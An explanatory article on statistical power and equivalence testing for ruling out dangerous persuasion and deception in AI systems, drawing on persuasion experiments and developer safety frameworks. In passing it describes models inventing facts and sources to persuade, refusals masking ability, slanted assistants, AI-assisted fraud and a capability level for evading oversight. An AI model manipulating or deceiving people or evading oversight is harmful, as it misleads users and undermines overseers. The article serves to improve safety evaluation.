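# Statistical power and equivalence testing for ruling out persuasion and deception capability in AI systems

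## Why a nonsignificant difference does not show the capability is absent

Statistical power is the probability that a study gives the result its designers are looking for, given a true effect of a stated size. Equivalence tests are methods for showing that any effect is smaller than a stated size. Both matter for AI because developers and independent researchers now run experiments to judge whether a system could persuade or deceive people to a dangerous degree. In a persuasion experiment, participants typically talk with a chatbot, and the researchers compare the change in their opinions or choices with the change in a group given a comparator, which may be no message, a written text, a human persuader or an older model. In a deception experiment, a model often plays a social game in which misleading the other players helps it win.

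If such an experiment finds no statistically significant difference, that result alone cannot support a rule-out claim, which is a statement that a system's capability lies below a stated level of concern. An invented study, small enough to check by hand, shows why.

### One hundred people per arm

Suppose researchers randomly assign 200 people to two groups, or arms, of 100. People in one arm talk to an AI that argues for a policy, and people in the other read a static text that argues for the same policy. Everyone then rates their support for the policy from 0 to 100. Within each arm, the ratings have a standard deviation of 20, so a typical rating is roughly 20 points from its arm's average. The average rating is 2 points higher in the AI arm.

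The effect is the true difference that the AI makes compared with the text, averaged over everyone whom the researchers might have recruited. The 2 points are only an estimate of it, since chance decided which people took part and which arm they landed in. The standard error is the typical size of that chance variation. For a difference between two averages it is

20 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 2.83 points.

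If the researchers repeated the study many times with new people, their estimates would scatter around the true effect with a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, which is larger than the estimate from this study.

To get a p-value, the researchers assume that the true effect is zero and calculate how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as theirs, in either direction. Their two-point difference is 0.71 standard errors, and chance would produce one at least that large about 48% of the time, so p ≈ 0.48. Researchers conventionally call a result "significant" only when p is below 0.05. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the calculation also assumes everything else about the study went right, for instance that the random assignment worked and that nobody chose which analysis to present after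 seeing the results.

The researchers can also compute a p-value for any assumed true effect other than zero. An assumed effect of 2 points gives p = 1 because it matches the estimate. As the assumed effect moves away from 2 in either direction, p falls, and it drops below 0.05 at about −3.5 and 7.5 points. The values in between form the 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that the test does not reject at an error rate of 5%. If many researchers computed such intervals from sound studies, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect, but this does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it.

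Some other assumed advantages fit the data as well as zero does, or better. Testing an advantage of 4 points gives p ≈ 0.48, the same as testing zero, because 0 and 4 are equally far from the estimate of 2. Testing an advantage of 3 points gives p ≈ 0.72. If the p-value of 0.48 is grounds for believing that the AI has no advantage, then there are equally good grounds for believing that its advantage is 4 points, and better grounds for believing that it is 3.

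### What a study of this size could have found

A significance test can lead to two kinds of error. A type I error, or false positive, is declaring a difference when the true effect is zero, and the 0.05 threshold holds its rate at 5%. A type II error, or false negative, is failing to find a difference that exists. In tests for a dangerous capability, a false negative is usually the more serious error, and the 0.05 threshold does not limit its rate, which depends on the size of the true effect. Power is one minus the false negative rate, so a study's power also varies with the size of the true effect.

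In the invented study the observed difference must reach about 5.5 points, or 1.96 standard errors, before it counts as significant. How often that happens depends on the truth:

| True advantage of the AI | Chance of a significant result | Chance of a nonsignificant result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5% | 95% |
| 2 points | 11% | 89% |
| 3 points | 19% | 81% |
| 5 points | 42% | 58% |
| 7.9 points | 80% | 20% |
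| 10 points | 94% | 6% |

The row at 80% gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that a study would find significant with a stated power, usually 80%. It is about 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 to reach the significance threshold and 0.84 so that 80% of estimates land beyond it. With 100 people per arm and this spread of ratings, that is about 7.9 points.

A study could realistically miss an advantage of 3 points. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had language models argue for political positions in three experiments with 76,977 British adults and measured agreement on a 100-point scale. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points further than a 200-word message written by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the gap was 3.60 points. Both models are well over a year old. If an AI in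 the invented study had GPT-4o's advantage over text, about four out of five research teams running the study would find no significant difference. The other fifth would overstate the advantage, because only estimates above 5.5 points are significant.

Power also depends on the comparator. In the last of the three experiments, the frontier models moved opinions by roughly 9 to 12 points compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, and a study with 100 people per arm would usually detect an effect of that size. The same study can be close to useless for testing whether an AI persuades better than a leaflet.

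### The slip in the reasoning

A significance test assumes there is no effect and checks whether the data conflict with that assumption. A nonsignificant result can occur because the true effect is zero or because the study is too imprecise to distinguish zero from a wide range of other effects.

A reader learns little from a nonsignificant difference in a study with 100 per arm. As the table shows, such a study gives a nonsignificant result 95% of the time if the true advantage is zero and 81% of the time if it is 3 points. A reader who thought those two possibilities equally likely, and who then hears only that the difference was nonsignificant, should raise the probability of zero advantage from 50% to about 54%.

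The classic statement of this point is *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995), a one-page note in the *British Medical Journal*. It discusses a trial comparing the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, in patients with bleeding varices. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. With that sample, they had a 5% chance of a significant result if the treatments differed by the amount they considered clinically worthwhile, no better than the false positive rate for identical treatments. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

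The same note describes a case where the misreading delayed a treatment that saved lives. Twenty-four trials tested clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, after heart attacks. Only five found a significant effect, but the pooled results showed that the drugs cut mortality by 22%. It would have been a mistake to count the other nineteen trials as evidence against the drugs. Small persuasion experiments on AI can be misread in the same way, because several nonsignificant results may together be good evidence that an effect exists.

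Altman and Bland also saw that how much harm the error does depends on what people do by default. A doctor who declines a new treatment until someone shows that it works is behaving sensibly, and a nonsignificant trial doesn't change what that doctor does. With a suspected hazard, however, people often go on as before unless someone shows harm. Altman and Bland gave the examples of pesticide residues in drinking water, electromagnetic fields and leukaemia, and BSE from cows, and questioned whether a lack of clear evidence justified inaction in such cases. Testing whether an AI system is dangerously persuasive is a similar case. If the developer will release the system unless the test shows a problem, then the lower the test's power, the more likely a dangerous system is to be released.

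A nonsignificant result from a high-power study is evidence that the capability is absent, but the data can still favour an advantage over no effect. If a study has 90% power against a 3-point advantage, learning only that its result was nonsignificant should raise the earlier reader's confidence that there is no advantage from 50% to about 90%. Power is calculated before the data exist, however, and once they do, the confidence interval is a better guide. Suppose a study with the same spread of ratings has 934 people per arm, which gives it 90% power against 3 points, and the observed advantage is 1.7 points. The result is nonsignificant (p ≈ 0.07), but the p-value for an assumed 3-point advantage is about 0.16, so the data fit a 3-point advantage better than they fit zero. The confidence interval runs from −0.1 to 3.5 points, so it includes 3. Greenland and colleagues list among their 25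 common misinterpretations the idea that high power and a p-value above 0.05 together mean that the results favour no effect.

People with statistical training regularly misread a nonsignificant result as showing no effect. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how researchers, students and professionals interpret such results. Among Australian university students, 39% read a nonsignificant result as "no effect" when it was presented as a significance test, compared with 13% when it was presented as a confidence interval. Intervals help less if the reader only checks whether they contain zero. When published researchers were shown two similar results as intervals, 95% of those who interpreted them without considering significance correctly called them similar, compared with 40% of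 those who did consider it.

How often researchers make this mistake is less certain. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Flawed’ use of non-significant data ‘killing further research’* (2026), a *PNAS* paper puts the figure at about half of research papers and conference presentations. The University of Oxford, where one of the paper's authors works, credits the figure only to unnamed "sources", so it is best treated as rough.

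### Sponsored books: a real case

One example from research on AI persuasion is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, in which Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American eBook readers choose a book from a large online catalogue. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five frontier models. A random fifth of the books shown were "sponsored", but participants did not know this. The study measured how often they chose a sponsored book.

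One arm, which Salvi and colleagues call Search–Placement, involved no AI. Participants typed queries into a search page, and the software moved the sponsored books to the top of each page of results. Of the 402 people in this arm, 90 (22.4%) chose a sponsored book, compared with the 20% expected if people chose at random. The difference is nonsignificant (exact test, p = 0.236), and the 95% confidence interval for the observed rate runs from 18.3% to 26.5%.

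That interval runs from 1.7 points below the 20% baseline to 6.5 points above it. It excludes a rise of 10 points, about the effect Salvi and colleagues planned for when they set their target of 400 people per arm. It does not exclude a rise of 5 points, and a shop where sponsored books rose from 20% to 25% of choices would sell a quarter more of them. With 402 people in the arm, a true rise of 3 points would come out significant only about one time in three, and the minimum detectable effect is close to 6 points. The result therefore does not show that moving sponsored books to the top of a search page has no effect, and the paper does not claim this. It describes the rate as "non-significantly above" chance.

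The paper's claim about the chatbot is less careful. In the Chat–Placement arm, the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, and 26.8% of participants chose a sponsored one. Salvi and colleagues write that replacing the search page with this chatbot "did not alter" the rate. The estimated difference between the two arms is 4.4 points, with an interval from −3.9 to 12.7. The interval is wide partly because they adjusted it to cover ten comparisons at once, but it still includes the 10-point effect they planned the study to detect. On these numbers, the chat format might have no effect, or it might raise sponsored choices by half.

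The data also don't show that placement works in a chat but fails on a search page. Chat placement beat the 20% baseline significantly (p < 0.001) and search placement did not, but only a direct comparison of the two arms can test whether their effects differ, and the interval for that comparison contains zero.

A similar problem affects a finding that matters more for policy. When the researchers told the chatbot to push sponsored books, 61.2% of participants chose one. When they also warned participants and put "Sponsored" labels on the books, 55.5% did. The difference was nonsignificant, and according to the abstract, labels "do not significantly reduce persuasion". But the confidence interval runs from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8, so the warning and labels may have reduced persuasion substantially. The 55.5% rate better supports the paper's view that labels are insufficient,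 because it is far above the 22.4% on the search page.

They had also predicted, before collecting data, that people would be equally good at spotting the sponsored books in the search and Chat–Placement arms. The difference was 0.8 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 3.7, and they marked this prediction "Supported". Under their stated rule, "Supported" means significant in the predicted direction, which a prediction of equality can never be. Detection accuracy in the search arm was only 2.9%, so the upper end of the interval would mean that accuracy more than doubled in the chat. To support a prediction of equality, they would have needed to specify the largest difference they would ignore and run an equivalence test against it.

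This problem does not affect the main result. The chatbot that pushed sponsored books beat the search page by 38.8 points, with an interval from 30.1 to 47.5, and 400 people per arm were ample to detect a difference that large. The problem is limited to comparisons that the researchers or their readers want to interpret as showing no effect.

### When a trivial effect is significant

Very large studies can lead to the opposite mistake of treating a significant difference as proof of the capability. The standard error shrinks as the number of participants grows, so with enough people almost any nonzero difference becomes significant. Greenland and colleagues add that in a large study, small violations of the assumptions can also produce a significant result. For example, if sceptical people were slightly more likely to abandon long chats, an AI that persuades nobody might show a significant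 "effect".

Hackenburg and colleagues report a real example of an effect that is significant but small. They tested whether giving the model information about the person it was talking to made it more persuasive, a common worry about AI and political microtargeting. Across their experiments it did, by 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. The estimate is about four standard errors from zero, so it is highly significant. But, as they note, it is small compared with other differences they measured, such as the 2.29 points gained by telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. Many readers would not separate significance from size. In one study reviewed by Lytsy and colleagues, 35% of 418 Spanish academic psychologists agreed that a significant result implies an important effect.

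If the invented study had 100,000 people per arm, the standard error would fall from 2.8 points to 0.09. If the AI's average were then 0.2 points above the written message's, p would be about 0.025. The researchers might report that their AI is significantly more persuasive than a written message, though the 95% interval would run from 0.02 to 0.38 points.

Someone who judged the two versions by significance alone would worry about the AI whose advantage is probably under 0.4 points and not about the one whose advantage might be 7. For a risk decision, the useful number is the upper end of the interval, which is 0.38 points in the large study and 7.5 in the small one. Whether even 0.38 points is harmless depends on how many people the system talks to and what it tries to persuade them of.

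## Stating the claim the study has to support

The upper end of a confidence interval limits only the effect of one model, prompted in one way, on one measure, among people like those who took part, compared with one alternative. "The AI is not dangerously persuasive" specifies none of this, so no study can support it. A study could, for example, support the claim that the share of British adults who sign a petition is less than 3 percentage points higher after a ten-minute conversation with model X, using the most persuasive prompt the testers could find, than after reading a page arguing for the same petition. Researchers need to write down such a claim before they collect data, because afterwards they could too easily choose the comparator or the measure on which the AI happened to look harmless.

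### The comparator

In Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), people rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words in its favour, and rated it again. The claims covered 28 topics on which few people have fixed views, such as rules for space exploration. Either a human volunteer or one of Anthropic's Claude models wrote each argument. The human arguments scored highest, but the difference between them and the second-placed arguments, by Claude 3 Opus, was not statistically significant. Claude 3 Opus was then Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic reported the result as "Claude 3 Opus is roughly as persuasive as humans", and the news site Axios dropped the "roughly" in its headline, *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* (2024).

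The study had 3,832 participants, but only three people rated each argument, and Anthropic set no margin within which two scores would count as equal. Anthropic also corrected its tests for the number of comparisons, which makes significance harder to reach. This is sensible when claiming a difference, but it makes a finding of "no difference" easier to get.

Readers took a nonsignificant difference from humans to mean that the AI had caught up, but a nonsignificant difference from an earlier model sounds reassuring. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concludes that the model falls short of the company's threshold for harmful manipulation, citing evidence that includes "no significant uplift versus prior models" and scores below the company's alert thresholds. A nonsignificant difference establishes neither parity with humans nor the absence of added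 risk. Either claim needs a margin and an interval that lies on the right side of it.

Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also miss gains that accumulate across models. Suppose each of five successive models is 2 points more persuasive than the last, and the developer tests each against its predecessor with 100 people per arm, as in the invented study above. Each comparison has an 89% chance of being nonsignificant, so there is a 56% chance that all five are. The developer would then have reported "no significant uplift" five times while persuasiveness rose by 10 points in total.

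Human comparators also vary between studies. Anthropic pointed out that its human writers were not experts in persuasion. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) later found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than people with a financial incentive to persuade, in live conversations about quiz answers. A claim that a model is "no more persuasive than a human" means little unless it specifies which humans, with what incentive, and in what format.

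### The direction

A rule-out claim concerns only an advantage that is too large, so it calls for a one-sided equivalence test of whether the advantage is smaller than the smallest effect of concern. Suppose that effect is 3 points, and a study finds the AI 4 points less persuasive than a written text, with an interval from −6.5 to −1.5. The data rule out a 3-point advantage. They do not show that the AI and the text are equivalent, because the AI could be 6 points worse, but a decision about release does not require equivalence.

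Equivalence in both directions is a stronger claim, which researchers need when a difference either way would matter. "As persuasive as humans" is such a claim. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) also uses two-sided equivalence, to test whether the software wrapped around a model changes the model's scores on safety benchmarks. A change in either direction would mean that tests of the bare model are inaccurate for the finished product. With a margin of 2 percentage points on each side, only 4 of the paper's 12 comparisons were equivalent.

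Persuasion studies rarely need to test for equivalence in both directions. If the AI truly has no advantage and the researchers want a 90% chance of success, testing both directions takes about a quarter more participants than testing one. If the AI is truly much worse than the comparator, a two-sided equivalence test will usually fail however many people take part, even though the model poses no persuasion risk on that measure.

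### The outcome

Most studies of AI persuasion measure only people's stated opinions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) also measured whether people acted, in two preregistered experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI tried to persuade participants in the treatment group to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or child poverty, under their own name and email address. Control participants chatted with an AI about an unrelated subject such as recycling. Everyone rated their support for the petition before and after the chat.

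The first experiment had 8,000 participants and 15 persuasive conditions, made by crossing five models with three kinds of prompt, and the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points. The second had 9,950 participants and compared eight persuasion strategies, and signing rose by 19.7 points. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 conditions and 0.18 across the eight strategies. Neither was significant, which suggests that attitudes are a poor stand-in for behaviour. Telling the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

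A heading in the paper calls the two effects "uncorrelated", which is too strong. The correlations are based on 15 and 8 data points, and their approximate 95% confidence intervals run from −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79. Chance error in each condition's estimates also tends to pull the observed correlation towards zero. The experiments could therefore have missed a fairly strong relationship.

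To put an upper limit on an AI's effect on behaviour by measuring only attitudes, researchers must show that a small effect on attitudes means a small effect on behaviour. This did not hold in the second experiment. The strategies' effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, yet even the strategy that hardly changed support raised signing by at least 16.2 points, as did all the others. An exploratory analysis suggests this happened because attitudes moved mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. A study of attitudes alone would largely miss an AI that is good at getting sympathisers to act.

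Counting a model's manipulative tactics can't replace measuring their effects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) found that how often a model used such tactics did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

### The people, the model and the prompt

The same work shows why the claim must also specify the people and the subject. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, and the results differed by subject and by country. An upper bound on how far a chatbot shifts British opinion on public policy is therefore weak evidence about how much it could influence people's financial decisions in India.

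Elicitation, testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability, can change the result as much as the choice of people. Anthropic wrote four prompts for its models and averaged the scores. The most persuasive prompt overall let the model invent facts and sources. Someone who wanted to misuse the model would pick the best prompt, so the average understates what that person could achieve.

Safety training can also hide an ability. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from FAR.AI, compared how readily released models attempt harmful persuasion, and found that GPT and Claude models had improved while Gemini had got worse. If a model declines to argue, a persuasion study will find a small effect, but this is weak evidence of how persuasive the model would be if someone got past the refusal. The claim should therefore state whether the testers used the released model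 or a version without its safeguards.

### Which error the test controls

An ordinary significance test assumes that the model has no advantage, so its 5% error rate limits false alarms, not the chance of clearing a dangerous model. An equivalence test assumes that the advantage is at least as large as the smallest effect of concern, so its 5% error rate limits the chance of clearing a model that has such an advantage. The chance of a false alarm then depends on the number of participants.

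The table shows the chance that each of the two approaches clears the AI in the earlier invented study, assuming that 3 points is the smallest effect of concern. The ratings in that study have a standard deviation of 20 points.

| True advantage | People per arm | Treating "nonsignificant" as clearance | One-sided equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 100 | 81% | 5% |
| 3 points | 934 | 10% | 5% |
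| 0 points | 100 | 95% | 28% |
| 0 points | 934 | 95% | 94% |

If a nonsignificant result is enough to clear a model, a developer benefits from running a small study, which is less likely to detect an effect. With an equivalence test, a small study clears even a harmless model only 28% of the time, so the developer has a reason to recruit more people.

People disagree about who should carry this burden. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals for AI treaties, contrasts two views. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove that a model is dangerous. Miotti and Wasil argue that developers should supply "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies in other high-risk industries commonly do. The first view calls for an ordinary significance test and the second for an equivalence test.

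### Google DeepMind's threshold as a written example

Google DeepMind's policy for severe risks defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds protections. The company introduced one for harmful manipulation in September 2025 in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people, so that one could reasonably expect additional harm "at severe scale". The current version of the policy, *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), published in April, keeps this wording and still calls the level exploratory.

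The definition specifies only part of what a study needs. In a footnote, the company defines "additional" harm as harm relative to a baseline without generative AI, so a comparison with the previous model cannot by itself show that a new one is below the level. The framework does not list the high-stakes contexts or quantify "substantially" or "severe". The outcome is "beliefs and behavior", which, read literally, would exclude a model that changed what people did but not what they believed. The petition experiments suggest that this is a realistic case.

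The definition does not settle what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under the rule in Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro report, if the company cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL), it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and adds protections. The judgement includes a safety margin for the limits of the company's tests and threat modelling. With an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, the company at first could not rule out that the model had reached the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but later analysis persuaded it that the model had not. If the company applied the same rule to manipulation, a small study with a nonsignificant result would be a reason to add protections.

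The April 2026 framework does not contain this rule. It uses "cannot rule out" only to define a new, lower level for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to evade oversight and work out its own circumstances. Otherwise, a model poses an acceptable risk if the assessment "indicates" that it has not reached any level. The previous version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), had essentially the same criterion. Under a loose reading of "indicates", a nonsignificant result could meet it. The company may still follow the stricter rule in practice, but the framework does not commit it to that.

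A developer can apply the stricter wording, "cannot rule out", consistently only if it has said what result would rule out a capability level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research organisation GovAI, calls the definition of the new stealth level "notably vague" because the framework does not make clear which evaluations would decide whether a model has reached it.

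### Proving a negative, and paying for it

An equivalence test only has to show that an effect is smaller than a stated size, so it avoids the common objection that developers can't show a capability is absent because nobody can prove a negative. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes a parallel case in which testers send a model many prompts and count the harmful outputs. If the model gives a harmful output on 1% of prompts, the chance that 299 independent prompts produce no harmful outputs is 0.99 to the power of 299, or about 5%. Seeing none in 299 prompts is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 1%. Kaur compares this with medicine, where disasters such as thalidomide led to a requirement for trials large enough to support the claims made from them.

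The objection does hold for very rare harms and for sweeping claims. Kaur calculates that if the rate in question is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts could not double the odds that the true rate is half as high. No number of clean results can show that a model is incapable of something however it is prompted. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends treating safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests, and a limit of 3 points under stated conditions can be such a conjecture.

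Cost is a harder problem, because a persuasion experiment needs hundreds or thousands of participants and developers release new models every few months. In 2024, Anthropic tried using models in place of human raters, but the models' scores did not correlate well with human judgements of persuasiveness.

A developer can limit the sample size by matching the error rate to the stakes, since 5% is only a convention. With the invented ratings and a 3-point limit, a study that accepts a 5% chance of clearing a dangerous model needs about 760 people per arm to have a 90% chance of clearing an AI that has no advantage. Accepting a 20% chance of clearing a dangerous model, which might be reasonable for a small release that the developer can reverse, lowers this to about 400 per arm. A developer about to publish the model's weights, which it cannot recall, might insist on 1%, which takes about 1,160.

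Developers also avoid testing every release in full. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes setting a safety buffer, measured in computing power or months of progress, and checking that a model is at least that far below the threshold. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, a later version of a model needed a new assessment if its capabilities had materially increased. The April 2026 framework adds a second condition, that the company believes the increase could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Skipping a new assessment saves money, but the case for the later version then depends on a further claim, that it is not much more manipulative than the version the company tested.

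The least demanding way to rule out a capability is to show that the model fails at an easier task. According to the treaty review, Righetti argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, though one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Google DeepMind reasoned this way about AI research in its Gemini 3 Pro report, arguing that a model with low scores on a benchmark covering only a narrow part of AI researchers' work was unlikely to speed up AI progress much. Such a test needs no human participants or precise measurement, provided that the easier task is a necessary step and the testers drew out the model's best performance.

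Developers mostly can't rule out dangerous persuasion by showing that a model fails an easier test, because current models already pass those tests. A short chat can change people's opinions and get them to sign petitions. A developer who wants to rule out dangerous persuasion therefore has to measure the size of the effect and compare it with a stated limit.

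## Choosing the smallest effect of concern

The smallest effect of concern determines how many people the researchers must recruit and what their result means. In the earlier study with 934 people per arm, the AI came out 1.7 points ahead. A one-sided equivalence test with a 5% error rate rejects any advantage above about 3.2 points, so the AI passes if the limit is 4 points and fails if it is 3.

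The limit also affects how many people a study needs. With the same spread of ratings, a 90% chance of clearing an AI that has no advantage takes about 6,900 people per arm if the limit is 1 point, about 760 if it is 3, and about 270 if it is 5. This gives researchers a reason to choose a generous limit, but a generous enough limit would clear any AI. In a comparison with no persuasive conversation, a large enough study with a limit of 15 points would have cleared every frontier model that Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

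### Working back from harm

The most direct method starts with an outcome that someone wants to prevent and works back to the effect per person that would cause it. Suppose a candidate is on course to lose an election by 10,000 votes. Her supporters use an AI to talk to a million people, of whom 60% will vote. If the conversations raise the share who back her by 1 percentage point, 6,000 voters switch to her. Each switch takes a vote from her opponent and gives one to her, so the gap closes by 12,000 votes and she wins. In general,

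change in the gap = 2 × people reached × share who vote × effect per person × share of the effect that lasts.

Changing 10,000 votes requires an effect of 0.83 points if the whole effect lasts until polling day, so 0.83 points is the smallest effect of concern in this scenario.

Persuasion usually fades, however. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 5,198 people to watch an unrelated video, to watch a teacher argue that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition, or to discuss the subject with a chatbot running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The chatbot raised support for such policies by 0.363 points on a five-point scale. Five weeks later the effect was 0.206 points, or 57% of the original. If the AI in the invented election talks to voters five weeks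 before polling day, its immediate effect must be about 1.5 points. If the effect kept fading at the same rate, conversations held ten weeks before would need an immediate effect of 2.6 points.

The answer moves much further with reach:

| People reached | Whole effect lasts | 57% lasts (five weeks) | 32% lasts (ten weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 8.3 points | 14.7 points | 25.9 points |
| 1 million | 0.83 points | 1.5 points | 2.6 points |
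| 10 million | 0.08 points | 0.15 points | 0.26 points |

Both inputs are hard to estimate. The 57% comes from attitudes to a policy, and votes may behave differently. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled field experiments in which US campaigns contacted voters by mail, phone, advertising or a visit. When the contact came more than two months before a general election, the average effect was 2.1 points immediately afterwards (95% interval −0.2 to 4.5) and −0.6 points when measured later (−2.5 to 1.4). Kalla and Broockman conclude that early persuasion decays before election day, but the later figure pools only four estimates, and its interval is consistent with an effect of more than a point. To estimate how much persuasion lasts, researchers need to measure opinions again after about as long as the scenario implies,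 as well as at the end of the chat.

Reach depends on who is doing the persuading. Chen and colleagues point out that a campaign must first get voters' attention, a step most studies skip by paying people to take part. With the cost of that step included, they estimated $48 to $74 per persuaded voter for a chatbot and $100 for traditional methods. At those rates, a million dollars would persuade 13,500 to 20,800 people by chatbot and 10,000 by traditional methods. Chen and colleagues add that campaigns can currently expand traditional methods much more easily. An outside group that has to buy its audience might belong in the top row of the table. A company that slanted an assistant with many millions of daily users would belong in the bottom row or below it.

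With a large audience, the harm method can set a limit too small for any study to test. If half of the participants would back the candidate anyway, and the researchers use no other information about them, ruling out a 0.83-point rise takes about 62,000 people per arm, and ruling out a 0.08-point rise takes about 6 million.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of election. There is always a closer election than the one in the example, and setting the limit by ever closer elections pushes it towards zero. In the Yale University press release *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), the political scientist Alexander Coppock notes that even the small effects of television advertisements could decide a close race. The calculation also assumes that the opponent does nothing. If both sides use the same AI, part of the effect may cancel out.

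The harm from deception could be financial. Suppose fraudsters use an AI to contact 200,000 people, each victim loses £1,000, and a regulator considers an extra £1 million in losses serious. That is 1,000 extra victims, so the smallest effect of concern is a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the share of people who fall for the fraud. Researchers who measure deception by how often a model wins a social game can't use this figure until they know how a higher win rate translates into more victims.

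Researchers will nearly always have to make a conversion like this, because they cannot ethically cause the harm they worry about. This is partly why Akbulut and colleagues chose outcomes that fall short of the "significant harm" in the EU's AI Act. They also wanted to detect effects that are small for each person but large when added up across a society.

### Using human persuaders as the yardstick

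Researchers who cannot say how much harm an effect would do can base the limit on the measured effect of a human persuader whose influence society already tolerates.

The best evidence comes from American campaigns. Besides the pooled experiments, Kalla and Broockman ran nine new studies with a canvassing organisation. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments that tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race on 34,000 people, with a car insurance advertisement as the control. The teacher's video in Chen and colleagues' study gives a third benchmark. The table converts the study's five-point scale to 0–100.

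| Human persuader | Outcome | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign contact in the last two months before a general election | Vote choice | 0.13 points | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| Campaign contact before a ballot measure | Vote choice | 3.2 points | 1.4 to 5.0 |
| Presidential advertisement shown in a survey | Vote intention | 0.7 points | −0.7 to 2.1 |
| Teacher's three-minute video, straight afterwards | Support for immigration policies | 8.7 points | 7.2 to 10.2 |
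| Teacher's three-minute video, five weeks later | Support for immigration policies | 4.9 points | 3.0 to 6.8 |

The largest of these effects is more than 60 times the smallest, so the choice of benchmark can decide the outcome. Kalla and Broockman attribute much of the variation to context. Close to a general election, voters have a party label to go by and have already heard both sides, whereas ballot measures carry no party label. People in the surveys are also certain to watch the message, which no campaign can guarantee, and support for a policy is probably easier to shift than a vote.

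Newer studies have added evidence without changing the conclusion for general elections. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a field experiment on digital advertisements with more than 1.1 million impressions and found a small, fairly precisely estimated effect on the Democratic vote share. Hewitt et al. (2024) obtained a large archive of tests that campaigns ran on their own advertisements through the firm Swayable, covering candidates in every Senate race that forecasters rated a toss-up in 2020 and 2022. An archive like this would be a suitable source for a benchmark of professional persuasion.

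This comparison is weak because it considers only the effect per contact, not the number of people reached. In Chen and colleagues' study, the chatbot and the teacher's video had almost the same effect (0.363 and 0.349 points on the five-point scale). But software that moves opinion by 9 points in a million simultaneous conversations might be cause for alarm, even though a teacher who moves it by the same amount is not. The limit also rises when researchers compare the AI with more persuasive people. Akbulut and colleagues cite studies in which AI models outdid paid persuaders and political consultants, and a limit based on the best of these people would be more lenient than one based on an ordinary canvasser.

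### Borrowing the margin rule from drug trials

Drug regulators have a formal way of turning an established effect into a margin. When an effective treatment for a serious illness exists, giving patients a placebo is usually unethical, so a company runs a non-inferiority trial, which compares its new drug with the existing one and tries to show that the new drug is not much worse. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how to set the margin in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016).

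A company sets the margin for a non-inferiority trial in two steps. It first pools past trials of the existing drug against placebo and takes the cautious end of the 95% confidence interval as the drug's established effect, which the FDA calls M1. It then decides how much of that effect patients could acceptably lose, and this smaller margin is M2. The FDA's example is reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, which the company tested against streptokinase. Past trials showed that streptokinase cut deaths by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower bound of 2.1. Reteplase had to keep at least half of that lower bound, so its trial had to rule out a rise in deaths of 1.05 points. It did, and the FDA approved the drug.

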